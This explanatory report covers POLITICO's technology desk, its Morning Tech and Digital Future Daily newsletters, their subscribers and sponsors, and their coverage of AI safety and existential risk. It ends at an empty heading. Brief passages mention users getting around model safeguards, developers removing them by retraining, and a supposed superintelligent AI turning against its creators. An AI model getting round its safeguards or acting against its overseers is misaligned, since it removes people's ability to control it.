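# POLITICO's technology desk and its AI coverage in Morning Tech and Digital Future Daily

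## What are Morning Tech and Digital Future Daily, and who produces them?

POLITICO is a news organisation that covers politics and government policy. Jim VandeHei, a former Washington Post reporter, and John Harris founded it in 2007, according to Fortune (2016). It belongs to Axel Springer, a German media company whose other titles include Business Insider, Bild and Welt, according to MediaPost's *'Politico' Powerhouse*. Owens's *How Politico kicked off the editorial newsletter renaissance* reports that Axel Springer paid $1 billion for POLITICO, and argues that Playbook, POLITICO's daily political email, was almost a decade ahead of its time. The newsroom has 550 journalists in seven countries, according to *Jonathan Greenberger*, a biography of the current editor in chief published by ISOJ, a journalism symposium.

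POLITICO's technology desk in Washington produces two newsletters that follow AI closely. Morning Tech (MT) is a weekday briefing for people who work on technology policy. Digital Future Daily (DFD), which POLITICO started in spring 2022, is an afternoon newsletter about emerging technology and power.

Some terms from the debate over AI's dangers appear in both newsletters. *AI safety* is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, though people in Washington use the phrase for several aims. *Existential risk* here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its donors fund work on AI risk.

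### One desk, two kinds of reader

Politico Pro is POLITICO's paid policy news and tracking service for organisations. POLITICO says the service began in 2011 and advertises it as covering 22 policy areas, with more than three times the content of the public site. Subscribers also get tools for tracking bills and regulations, transcripts of congressional hearings and directories of government staff. In 2020, MediaPost's *'Politico' Takes Daily Newsletters Weekly For Some Readers* put the starting price in the high four figures. Roush (2026), writing on the trade site Talking Biz News, relayed an Adweek report that base subscriptions still cost several thousand dollars.

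The technology desk writes for both Pro and the public site. In August 2025, POLITICO advertised for a deputy technology editor whose first listed duty was to assign and edit "breaking news for both subscribers and the POLITICO homepage". The advertisement, reprinted in *Politico seeks deputy tech editor* (Roush, 2025), also gave the editor oversight of the newsletters, the public site and the subscriber service.

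The desk can cover a story first for subscribers and later for the public. In November 2025 two of its reporters, Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui, obtained a draft executive order telling the Justice Department and other agencies to stop states from regulating AI. Subscribers read about it on 20 November in the Morning Tech issue *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025). Three weeks later, after President Trump announced he would sign such an order, Bordelon and Gabby Miller explained the dispute on the desk's public podcast.

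DFD has passed on subscriber reporting in much the same way. On 6 December 2023, *The stakes for tech's future in '24* (Robertson, 2023) summarised a story about the European Union's AI Act that Robertson's colleague Gian Volpicelli had reported that day for Pro's European subscribers. DFD's edition of 17 June 2024, *It's Trump's 'technopoly' now* (POLITICO, 2024), also carried a house advertisement urging readers to subscribe to Pro for its defence coverage.

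### Morning Tech

Morning Tech is a tip sheet, a newsletter of short items (scoops, documents, job moves, events) for people inside one field. Miller's issue of 20 November 2025 is a fair example. She opened with a longer item on Saudi Arabia's crown prince, who was leaving Washington with an AI agreement and promises of American chips. She then covered the draft executive order, the attempt to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and a Senate bill on liability for recommendation algorithms. The rest of the issue listed new board members, links to other outlets, and the day's hearings and panels, from an export-control hearing in the House to a think-tank discussion of AI risk. The writing is brisk and assumes a lot of background knowledge. Readers will struggle if they don't know that the "NDAA" is the defence bill, or why the agreement of "all four corners" (the leaders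 of the relevant committees) matters to its passage.

POLITICO phased out the free daily edition of Morning Tech. In June 2020 it said that readers without a Pro subscription would get its specialist morning newsletters once a week, while subscribers would keep the daily version. It said it was making the change because its professional subscribers had distinct information needs. Talking Biz News reported that several titles would switch on 13 July and that Morning Tech, which the notice called Morning Technology, would follow in the autumn. By November 2025 Morning Tech was going out from Pro's own email system, with a footer directing recipients to Pro's newsletter settings.

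DFD seems to have replaced the free weekly edition, though this is less certain. *Why Biden's base is in distress* (Lizza and Daniels, 2022), the 5 April 2022 issue of Playbook, carried a house advertisement for DFD as "our morning technology newsletter, re-imagined". POLITICO made the same change to its energy coverage. In *Morning Energy is Changing*, it told readers that a new free newsletter, Power Switch, would replace Morning Energy for them, and that Morning Energy would go only to Pro subscribers. The free newsletter offered "high-level conversation" and the paid one "actionable" news. The same division fits the two technology newsletters well, though POLITICO may not have described it to technology readers in those words. The company still worked this way in July 2026, when it announced a new set of five energy and environment newsletters, four of them for Pro subscribers only.

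The names of Morning Tech's main authors survive only in patches:

- **Cristiano Lima** wrote it until early 2019, then moved to a Capitol Hill beat.
- **Alexandra Levine** took over in March 2019. She came from the New York Times, where she had run the New York Today newsletter. Roush (2019), in *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter*, has the memo.
- **Brendan Bordelon** arrived from National Journal in January 2022 and wrote it for about a year.
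- **Katherine Long**, an assistant editor who co-wrote POLITICO's newsletter on gender and politics, joined the desk in late October 2025 to "anchor" it, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*.
- **Gabby Miller** had the byline on 20 November 2025.

The last two overlap, since Long was on the team list at the foot of Miller's issue. Either the handover was gradual or the two were sharing the work. The sequence also has gaps, the longest between Bordelon's move in 2023 and the autumn of 2025.

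### Digital Future Daily

DFD had a different purpose from the start. Lizza and Daniels announced it to Playbook's readers as "an afternoon newsletter focused on the new digital landscape". Derek Robertson was returning to POLITICO to lead it, and Ben Schreckinger would write two editions a week on cryptocurrency and the blockchain. That was the only specialist beat in the announcement, and AI coverage came later.

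The 6 December 2023 edition shows what Digital Future Daily had become. Under a tagline about how new technology "is upending the global economy and its power structures", Robertson ran a long interview with Nancy Scola, a former POLITICO reporter, about what the 2024 election could mean for the technology industry. Two shorter pieces on the EU's AI Act followed, then a joke tweet about AI reasoning and five links. The edition has one long interview where Morning Tech would have a dozen items, and Robertson explains more. It has no calendar of hearings or list of job moves. Anyone who received a forwarded copy could sign up through a link.

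The team list that day named Schreckinger, Robertson, Mohar Chatterjee, Steve Heuser, Nate Robson and Daniella Cheslow. Below it was a note that Schreckinger, who was hired to cover cryptocurrency, also invests in it. Heuser and Robson were also on Morning Tech's list two years later, which strongly suggests that a single desk produced both newsletters. Robertson was still writing DFD in June 2024, with help from Chatterjee.

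After that, the record is sparse. The latest edition that can be dated is *the year in 5 questions* (2024), a December round-up in which outside contributors looked back on the year. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht, called AI tools "incredible" but thought it incongruous to treat them as equivalent to nuclear bombs. It is unclear whether POLITICO still publishes DFD in late 2026, under that name or another, and who, if anyone, succeeded Robertson.

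The desk's reporters also appear on the podcast POLITICO Tech. Steven Overly hosted it in late 2025, when it came out on Thursdays, and TuneIn lists episodes up to 18 December of that year. Speakers at POLITICO's AI & Tech Summit in September 2025 included Senator Ted Cruz and the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan. In an episode released the same week, Bordelon and his colleague Anthony Adragna discussed the speakers' remarks. A later POLITICO events notice, *Announcing*, promotes two autumn "Decoded" summits on AI, one in Washington and one in San Francisco.

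### The desk and its editors

The technology desk began as part of the paid service, Politico Pro. In 2019 it was still called the "Pro Technology team", and Marty Kady, an editor at Politico Pro, announced its hires. Bob King was the editor who did the most to build it. Sudeep Reddy, then a senior newsroom manager, later credited him with laying the foundation of POLITICO's technology coverage over much of a decade. By 2022 Clea Benson was overseeing the desk's leaders.

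In January of that year, in the first of two reorganisations, POLITICO completed the leadership of a combined technology and cybersecurity team, with Heidi Vogt as editor and Konstantin Kakaes, from MIT Technology Review, as deputy. *Politico merges tech and cyber teams, hires deputy editor* (Roush, 2022) reproduced Reddy's announcement, which highlighted debates over online speech, antitrust, election interference and ransomware, but not AI.

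Later in 2022 Reddy made Steve Heuser POLITICO's first global technology editor. Heuser had been editing POLITICO Magazine and before that had launched The Agenda, a POLITICO publication on policy. In the memo, which Talking Biz News published, Reddy called him "the architect of Digital Future Daily" and described the newsletter, launched that spring, as a preview of the new job. Heuser's background in magazine editing helps to explain why DFD reads so unlike a tip sheet. As global technology editor, he was to rethink the scope of technology reporting, work with the U.S. and European teams, and develop new products with the business side. Reddy praised his earlier projects on 5G, the digital divide, cyberwar and the Internet of Things, and again did not mention AI.

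Heuser didn't either in January 2023, when he announced the next round of changes, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Benton Ives, a former POLITICO Congress editor, had become deputy technology editor. Bordelon was to leave Morning Tech once POLITICO found a replacement and start a new beat, Tech Influence, on the industry's power over policy and politics. His best-known work on AI came out of that beat. Heuser's memo, also on Talking Biz News, described global technology as one of POLITICO's growth areas for the year and mentioned special editions of DFD from CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas.

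Staff memos are limited evidence of what reporters cover, because they are written to congratulate people and a reporter can cover a subject long before it appears in a job title. But they and other hiring notices show roughly when AI entered the desk's job titles. Chatterjee, who has master's degrees in computer science and journalism, was still a fellow in Heuser's January 2023 memo. POLITICO later hired her to cover technology and artificial intelligence, as Talking Biz News reported, and hers seems to be the desk's first reporting post with AI in the description. In February 2025, Chase DiFeliciantonio came from the San Francisco Chronicle to cover a narrower subject, AI and automation policy in California (Roush, 2025, *Politico hires DiFeliciantonio to cover AI policy in California*). Tyler Katzenberger, a former POLITICO intern in the state, joined to cover technology policy more generally.

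By August 2025 AI had become central to how the desk described itself. Its advertisement for a deputy editor defined the beat as the relationship between the technology industry and government "as the two power bases rapidly converge". The advertisement listed AI first among the things this convergence shapes, and placed the beat in the context of a global contest over "the next wave of AI growth". The desk also wanted someone who would hold the powerful accountable at a time when what counts as "power" is changing.

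POLITICO hired John Hewitt Jones as deputy tech editor in November 2025. He had led congressional policy coverage at Bloomberg Government, across technology, defence, health care and transportation, and had earlier been managing editor of FedScoop, which covers the federal government's use of technology. The editors tied his appointment to a larger investment in technology coverage, including an expansion of the team in California, in a memo printed in *Politico hires deputy tech editor, names deputy health care editor* (Roush, 2025). He was to report to Heuser.

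That arrangement lasted less than four months. Roush (2026), in *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures*, reported on 5 March 2026 that Heuser had left in a restructuring. When Harris announced in January that he would step back as editor in chief, Korach (2026), in *POLITICO's Messy Playbook*, had described a year of staff cuts and prominent departures at the company. The company had also lost about $8 million in government subscriptions to Pro during the Trump administration's cost-cutting, according to Mediaite's *Politico Names New Editor in Chief Amid Weeks of Industry Intrigue*. Jonathan Greenberger, until then an executive vice president, took over from Harris on 1 May.

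It is unclear who leads the technology desk in late 2026. Roush did not name a successor when reporting Heuser's departure. Hewitt Jones was the obvious candidate as deputy, but that is a guess based on the organisation chart. King and Benson, who ran or oversaw the desk before Heuser, were still at POLITICO in July 2026. That month they co-signed a memo about new transportation reporters, published in *Politico taps two to cover transportation* (Roush, 2026). One of the hires, Sam Larreal, had been covering AI and Silicon Valley's influence in Washington for the news site NOTUS.

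## Who reads the newsletters, who pays for them, and how does an item get in?

Morning Tech reaches subscribers at about 6 a.m., according to a podcast note from the University of North Carolina. Gabby Miller's issue of 20 November 2025 shows what they get and where the material comes from.

### One issue, item by item

In her lead item, Miller reported that the Saudi crown prince had raised his pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The Commerce Department had just approved the sale of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to Humain, a Saudi AI company, and G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. A chip company's lobbyist would look for the conditions, which were "rigorous security and reporting requirements" overseen by the Bureau of Industry and Security. A congressional aide who opposed the sales could borrow an argument from Janet Egan of the Center for a New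 American Security, a think tank, who told POLITICO that such deals give leverage to an authoritarian regime with strong links to China. Miller also warned that it wasn't clear how much of the week's news was new, which is useful to anyone who has to brief a boss on the announcements. Qualcomm's "AI engineering center" in Riyadh, for example, followed an announcement in May.

The leaked draft order on state AI laws came next, and it is the kind of news subscribers pay for. Under the draft, a Justice Department task force would challenge the laws, and the commerce secretary would have 90 days to publish a review of the "onerous" ones. States with strict rules could lose federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission would also have roles. A lobbyist who read this could tell which four agencies to call before the order was official. A White House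 official told POLITICO that any talk of an order was speculation until an official announcement. Six days later Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, attacked the plan in a letter, with the caveat "if accurate". It is unclear whether her office relied on POLITICO's reporting.

Miller then turned to the prospects in Congress for preemption (a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws), which Trump wanted to put into the annual defence bill. A person close to the House Republican leadership said the hard part was getting the relevant committee leaders to agree. Someone else, familiar with the talks, found it "hard to see this coming together". POLITICO named neither source. Readers get a forecast they could not easily get elsewhere, but they can't tell whether either source wanted the measure to look doomed.

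The Senate bill on recommendation algorithms, from John Curtis and Mark Kelly, appeared after a letter from more than 250 groups and a plug for the podcast. Companies would be liable for promoting posts that lead to "foreseeable bodily injury or death", and a platform's lobbyist needs little more than that phrase and the names of the two offices.

Readers learn from the job moves whom to call, and the employers get a little free publicity. The calendar works similarly, since anyone can email an event to the desk. The two think tanks whose experts Miller quoted on Saudi Arabia, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both had events listed that day.

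### How groups place material

Miller labelled the 250-group letter "First in MT", meaning that Morning Tech had it before other outlets. The letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), urged Congress to keep preemption out of the defence bill. It was addressed to the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both armed services committees, who were largely the people whose agreement Miller's sources said the measure needed. The letter went out on Wednesday and the item ran on Thursday morning. *Over 250 organizations urge Congress to oppose a ban* (2025), from the rival trade service MLex, was timestamped 17:44 GMT, or 12:44 p.m. in Washington, a few hours after the Morning Tech item.

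An exclusive of a few hours is enough to benefit both sides. The newsletter gets an item its competitors lack, with almost no reporting time. Demand Progress gets its letter in front of congressional staff at the start of the day, right below the news that makes it relevant. In the same issue, two other advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, had a letter to the House majority leader asking to see the text of the preemption proposal. It got one sentence among the short links. The exclusive probably helped Demand Progress get more space, though its 250 signatories would have helped too.

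The arrangement can distort the news in small ways, and this item has some examples:

- **Who was behind it.** Miller listed Demand Progress as one of the signatories. According to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), the group's own press release, it convened the letter and had also led the campaign against an earlier moratorium on state AI laws. A reader of Morning Tech would see a broad coalition and miss the organiser.
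- **Old words.** The sentences that Miller quoted already stood in a letter that Demand Progress (2025) sent in May against that earlier proposal. Either the group reused its text or Morning Tech quoted the wrong letter. The position is the same in both cases, but it suggests that someone put the item together quickly.
- **No reply.** Nobody in the item argues for preemption, although Miller had given Trump's case and named some of his industry allies just above it.

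Miller did leave out the group's most heated language. The group's policy director said in the press release that only "Big Tech executives and the allies they bought" wanted the ban.

Once an item has run, the group can use it again. Demand Progress posted the whole issue on its website. The footer shows that POLITICO had sent that copy to Alfred Ng, one of the reporters who helped with the issue, and it reached the group as a forwarded email. It is unclear who forwarded it. Senator John Hickenlooper's office also posted a printout of *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation*, the Morning Tech of 6 February 2024, in which Culhane (2024) had given a paragraph to his new AI framework. The printout ends with the names of two Pro account managers, so the office was very likely a subscriber.

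People also use the newsletter to preview what they are about to say. In that issue, the dean of engineering at Oakland University in Michigan shared his testimony with Morning Tech before a House hearing on AI research. He wanted the government to open its research programmes to more universities. Culhane pointed out that his own university was ineligible for some of them, which let readers see his stake in the proposal. A few items later she summarised the yearly policy agenda of BSA, a software trade group, almost entirely in BSA's own terms.

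The NewDEAL Forum, a nonprofit whose members include state officials, gave Morning Tech a report on how local governments should use AI. Mak (2026), in *A rulebook for the AI in your glasses*, described the report as "shared exclusively with POLITICO's Morning Tech team" and as a rebuke to Trump's order against state AI laws. The wording suggests that Mak was writing for a different POLITICO page or newsletter, in which case the exclusive reached both audiences. NewDEAL's website dates Mak's piece to October 2026, but the piece calls Dorcey Applyrs the "Mayor-elect" of Albany, which points to late 2025.

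All of this favours organisations that have a press officer and know the desk's reporters. A researcher with an important finding but no such contacts would probably find it harder to get an item in.

### Who subscribes and what they pay

POLITICO advertises Pro as a way to "influence the policy agenda — before anyone else". Kate Day, a senior editor at POLITICO in Europe, told Maher (2025) that the customers are people in government, lobbying organisations and businesses who need policy information for their jobs (*Politico Europe reports 'significant growth' as its team reaches 350 people*). In about 2019 the company said Pro had 25,000 subscribers across all policy areas, in 4,500 organisations, according to Business Insider's *As new tech startups muscle into the pricey DC subscription market*. The circulation of Morning Tech and Digital Future Daily is unclear.

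Published prices are quoted on different terms but are roughly consistent. Business Insider gave a starting price of $5,000 a year. An older, undated profile by Subscription Insider put it at $5,000 per person for each policy area, rising to the low six figures for large site licences, with separate rates for government agencies and nonprofits. Fox News reported in February 2025, without giving a source, that a base subscription cost $12,000 to $15,000 for three users, which works out at $4,000 to $5,000 each.

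Pro subscriptions brought in over $100 million in 2023, more than half of POLITICO's revenue, according to a Vanity Fair figure cited in Michigan Public's *How conspiracy theories about Politico led Trump to cancel subscriptions* (2025). Day put the share at 50 to 60 per cent.

The government's payments to POLITICO came to public attention by accident. On 4 February 2025 a technical fault delayed POLITICO's payroll. Pro-Trump accounts on X looked up the company in the federal spending database and concluded that the foreign aid agency USAID had been funding it. Axios' *DOGE targets government media subscriptions after MAGA attacks* (2025) corrected the claim, reporting that the whole federal government had paid POLITICO $8.2 million over 12 months, about $24,000 of it from USAID. The White House announced on 5 February that the payments would stop. An official then told the government's contracting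 agency to "pull all contracts" for POLITICO and three other outlets, according to an email quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

The episode gave outsiders an unusually detailed look at the readership. By Fox News's count from the official database, the largest federal customers were the health department ($1.37 million), Interior ($1.35 million) and Energy ($1.29 million). Commerce, which approves exports of AI chips, paid $485,572. Members of Congress subscribe too, including some of POLITICO's critics. CBS News' *Trump makes misleading claims about government payments to Politico* reported from House records that Representative Lauren Boebert, who accused POLITICO of "grift", had spent more than $7,000 of her office's money on it. The Speaker's office had paid over $9,000.

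The government's total spending is less clear. A senior POLITICO executive put it at more than $16 million, about twice the official figure, according to *News outlet Politico got dragged into the USAID chaos* (Dyos, 2025). House offices might account for some of the gap, but probably not much. The spending watchdog OpenTheBooks counted $11.9 million from House offices since 2017, or roughly $1.5 million a year (cited in RealClearInvestigations, *Waste of the Day*, 2025).

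Either way, the government was a small customer. Maher estimated that the lost contracts were about 3 per cent of turnover, and Day said the company was "not overly reliant" on any one client. In *A note to our readers*, Sheikholeslami and Harris (2025) said that most Pro subscribers worked in the private sector and that 90 per cent renewed each year. This protects POLITICO against pressure from a single angry customer, but it does less about the overlap between the people who buy the service and the people its reporters write about and depend on for tips. A desk in that position might well come to see AI policy as its customers do, as a contest over bills and agencies, and give less attention to whether the policies would work.

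POLITICO also competes for these readers with Punchbowl News, Axios, Washington Post Intelligence and others. On 20 November, Axios (2025) led its AI newsletter with the same Saudi deals. Tani (2026), in *Politico announces layoffs, new product*, read POLITICO's plan for a paid service for investors as an implicit admission that the market had become more crowded. This competition makes a "First in MT" label more valuable, which gives groups with news to offer a bit more leverage.

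### Sponsors and the OpenAI deal

Sheikholeslami and Harris described two businesses in their note. Advertising and sponsorship support the public site and newsletters, while subscriptions support Pro. Morning Tech now has both kinds of income. Miller's issue was "Presented by the Don't Break What Works project", a campaign of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. In clearly labeled messages near the top and at the end, the association said the App Store Freedom Act would expose phone users to malware and fraud, and it told Congress to reject the bill. None of the news items covered the bill, so readers saw only the sponsor's argument. That doesn't show that the sponsor kept the bill out, since there may have been no news about it that day.

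DFD offers a better test of whether sponsors influence coverage. Meta's Instagram sponsored the edition of 3 October 2024. The lead story, *The policy risk inside Mark Zuckerberg's glasses* (Robertson, 2024), discussed the concerns that Meta's new glasses could raise for policymakers. A sponsor with a say over coverage is unlikely to have chosen that headline. Meta kept advertising with the company, and a November 2024 edition of Playbook ran a message from Meta promoting its open source AI (POLITICO, 2024).

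Sheikholeslami and Harris insisted that POLITICO has "no hidden agenda", and nothing in these editions contradicts them, but that is weak evidence. If sponsors did have an influence, it would probably keep some stories from being assigned, which a reader of the finished newsletters could not see. Advertising more obviously affects who gets to speak. Day described POLITICO's advertising as "high-value" and "highly-targeted", and a trade group that can afford it reaches congressional staff in its own words on the day it chooses, while Demand Progress had to persuade a reporter to cover it.

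POLITICO's owner, Axel Springer, also does business with OpenAI, which the technology desk covers. In December 2023 the two companies signed a licensing deal that lets ChatGPT summarise articles from Axel Springer's titles, including POLITICO. Miller mentioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in passing on 20 November without noting the deal. Such a brief mention hardly needed a disclosure, and it doesn't show how POLITICO handles disclosure in stories about OpenAI itself.

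The commercial ties have grown since then. By April 2025 Pro subscribers could use an AI system that writes policy reports from POLITICO's data and journalism. In late 2026 POLITICO began testing a way for some energy subscribers to read its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. If POLITICO extends this to technology subscribers, they could read its coverage of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft through those companies' products.

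## How did AI safety and existential risk become regular subjects?

In the autumn of 2022, POLITICO was still promoting Digital Future Daily for its crypto coverage. It had planned a crypto policy conference for 1 December, with Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Cynthia Lummis as featured speakers. After postponing the conference, POLITICO used the event's page, *2022 Crypto Summit* (2022), to direct people to the newsletter to "stay up to date on the latest in crypto". It gave no reason for the delay, but the crypto exchange FTX had collapsed in November.

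OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, the day before the summit would have taken place. DFD's lead story that day, *The GOP's new path to the future* (Robertson, 2022), was about Republican senators who had come to support subsidies for the tech industry and advanced manufacturing. Another edition that month described protests in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that Meta and other companies were then promoting.

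It is unclear whether DFD or Morning Tech mentioned existential risk before ChatGPT. The DFD editions from 2022 that are easy to find are too few to show that the subject was missing, or to compare lead stories fairly before and after ChatGPT. The evidence for later years also comes from a selection of editions, mostly about AI, so it shows how DFD's writers treated AI risk better than how often they wrote about it.

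AI joined DFD's older subjects without replacing them. In late January 2023, Schreckinger (2023) asked in *2023's crypto characters to watch* who would replace FTX's indicted founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as the face of crypto. In June, Digital Future Daily (2023) had an exclusive on a metaverse report that Meta produced with the research arm of The Economist. Crypto was the lead subject again in October 2024, when Robertson (2024) wrote in *Crypto's big campaign flex* about the pro-crypto candidates likely to enter Congress.

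### Spring 2023

DFD's editors devoted a week in late April 2023 to generative AI. The first three days covered the music business, AI inventors and data rights (Digital Future Daily, 2023), and the fourth covered chatbots that answer patients' questions. Friday's piece, *5 questions for Fairplay AI's Kareem Saleh* (Chatterjee, 2023), was an interview with the company's co-founder.

The risk of human extinction from AI was already in the news by then. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. DFD may have mentioned the letter during its AI week, but none of the five editions was mainly about it. The editors seem to have thought readers needed help understanding what AI was doing to existing industries and laws.

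At the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At about the same time, DFD was covering a faked video of an explosion near the Pentagon that had briefly lowered the S&P 500 by a quarter of a percent. DFD also listed mass blackmail, propaganda and financial fraud as dangerous things people might do with AI. It is unclear how the two newsletters covered the extinction statement or the pause letter.

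That spring, POLITICO did publish an argument that machines might turn on people, though it came from outside the technology desk. In an essay for POLITICO Magazine, the economist Sam Hammond called AI "an enormous threat" that "deserves an enormous response". He acknowledged more immediate problems, such as misinformation and lost jobs, but gave more weight to the idea that a superintelligent machine might quickly start working against its creators.

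### How DFD's writers handled extinction claims

POLITICO held its AI & Tech Summit on 27 September 2023. Robertson (2023), in *Why AI is such a hard problem for DC*, found the speakers fairly united on competing with China but vague about what to do at home. He quoted Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence contractor Anduril, on how stupid a company would feel if it had bet on good relations with China. Representative Jay Obernolte was still asking whether to create a new agency for AI or leave it to existing regulators. Senator Todd Young expected Congress to pass "at least some narrow pieces" of regulation but gave few details.

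Nobody Robertson quoted in that story talked about extinction, but a POLITICO poll of the audience found that attendees were more worried about existential risks than about global competition. Robertson gave this result half a sentence, without figures, and moved on with the words "Whatever the concern". Later in the story, he summarised an essay by the technologists Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who sorted the AI debate into three camps: "Doomsayers" worried about existential risk, "Reformers" worried about inequality and "Warriors" worried about China. Robertson's wording was not quite even-handed, since he described the Doomsayers as "obsessed" and the Reformers as "concerned".

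Five weeks later, the newsletter led with extinction because the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *A prism on the AI future* (Robertson, 2023) contrasted two politicians' views. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, feared that a "God-like" AI could wipe out the human race, and wanted to rein in the most powerful models. Vice President Kamala Harris was more worried about harm AI was already doing, and asked whether a flood of AI-made disinformation was not also "existential for democracy".

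Robertson described the split fairly, noting that the summit's declaration, which China also signed, covered both kinds of risk. His choice of quotations was more lopsided. He directly quoted Harris, Nick Clegg of Meta, who complained that governments' rules didn't fit together, and a group of open-source advocates, including Meta's Yann LeCun, who warned that rushed regulation could concentrate power. He only paraphrased Sunak. Robertson called the extinction threat "theoretical" and traced the prime minister's fear to "speculation" by some academics and AI developers.

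By May 2024, DFD was covering the dispute over what "safety" meant. It reported on an argument on X between Scott Wiener, a California state senator with a bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Brian Chau, the director of an AI nonprofit, who accused him of trying to crush OpenAI's competitors. DFD summarized the debate as two positions, which it admitted were crude. One was that rich developers scare regulators with far-fetched dangers to lock smaller rivals out of the market, and the other was that reckless engineers are heading for bioterrorism or a nuclear winter.

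DFD called David McDonald, who had worked on language software for decades, for an outside view. He said that chatbots cannot think and have no intentions, and that he didn't "see any danger" in human-like AI. His confidence now looks misplaced. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was saying that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted every leading company to slow down and to treat a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as if it had been its own.

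In a July 2024 lead item, *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly*, Overly (2024) interviewed the director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. Kelly mainly argued that safety helps innovation, because people won't adopt a technology they don't trust. She acknowledged that users could get around a model's safeguards too easily, that developers could remove them with further training, and that watermarks on AI-generated content were easy to remove. The harms she listed ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to future risks to public safety and national security.

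Kelly didn't mention extinction, and Overly didn't ask about it. This was probably due more to the format than to any editorial policy. Digital Future Daily asked its Friday guests a standard set of questions, including which book had most shaped their idea of the future.

In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people in every area. Digital Future Daily (DFD) mentioned "possibly disastrous existential consequences" near the top of its article, then focused on what Altman stood to gain. Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI would end once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI was also losing money, and Altman wanted the federal government's help with power plants and data centres. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told DFD that the term AGI was "lazy and misleading", and thought Altman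 was using it because of the Microsoft contract.

Across these editions, POLITICO's writers treated extinction as something powerful people believe in, or find it useful to talk about, and looked for the interests behind it. That is reasonable for political reporters, and Altman's announcement deserved some suspicion. But the independent experts they called in 2024 and 2025 were mostly sceptics. A regular reader would have known who feared extinction and who might profit from the fear, but would have struggled to explain why a computer scientist might share it.

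### Events and editorial choices

Governments set much of DFD's agenda in late 2023. Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October, and *AI vs. the health bureaucracy* (Robertson, 2023) led with it that afternoon. The Bletchley summit opened two days later. In December, European negotiators agreed on the text of the AI Act, the subject of *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law* (Robertson, 2023). A technology newsletter in Washington could hardly have ignored any of these events, but the editors did choose the angle, which for the executive order was health care.

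POLITICO also prompted some of the coverage itself. It organised the September 2023 summit and chose to ask the audience about existential risk. Two DFD editions that autumn, Schreckinger's *AI vs. public opinion* (2023) and Robertson's *What people actually think about AI* (2023), covered public attitudes. In December, Schreckinger's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) relayed Brendan Bordelon's investigation of the money behind AI policy groups.

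The idea for the interview with Nancy Scola about the 2024 election, which Robertson published the same month, also came from the newsletter. Scola expected a second Trump administration to ask how AI could benefit the United States, whereas Biden's had asked how to make it safe for Americans. Her forecast held up well. The interview's only mention of a deadly machine was a joke about Trump waking up one day convinced that his smart toaster wanted to kill him.

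All these projects came after ChatGPT had drawn intense public attention to AI. The desk decided how to cover AI risk and how suspicious to be of it, but saying that its editors put the subject on Washington's agenda would probably overstate their influence.

### Rival meanings of "AI safety"

By 2025, the desk often covered AI safety as part of another dispute. The Morning Tech of 20 November 2025, for example, presented AI law mainly as a dispute over preemption.

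In July 2026 POLITICO made the confusion the subject of a briefing by its AI reporters. The announcement, Politico Pro's *The Fault Lines of AI Safety* (2026), called the term "a political Rorschach test" and gave four things that people mean by it:

- guarding against existential threats
- protecting children and workers
- defending national security
- avoiding regulations that could slow innovation

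Existential threats are the concern of Schneier and Sanders's Doomsayers, and national security is the concern of their Warriors. Protecting children and workers is close to what their Reformers wanted, and the subject wasn't new to POLITICO. At the 2023 summit, Senator Ed Markey had called for tighter AI safety rules for children and teenagers, just after asking Meta to delay its chatbots until someone had studied their effects on young people.

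In 2023 there was no separate camp for avoiding regulation. It is an odd definition of safety, since wanting to avoid regulation is usually a reason to do less about safety. POLITICO probably included it because the people who held that view had become too powerful to leave out. The announcement promised to explain "shifting alliances across industry and the Trump administration". Bordelon, one of the four speakers, now had AI as well as Tech Influence in his job title.

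The argument intensified sharply in September. After Amodei published his call to slow down, Elon Musk and Altman said they agreed. Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suspected a bid for "regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". His suspicion closely resembled the ghost-story theory that DFD had called crude in 2024.

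Candidates also had to take positions. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate, broke with Trump and said "we must slow down development of AI". In Colorado, a political action committee with money from Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. Hashim and colleagues, who reported these examples, openly call Trump's policy "terrible", but the examples suggest that some Republican strategists had noticed the voters' mood.

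### The September 2026 poll

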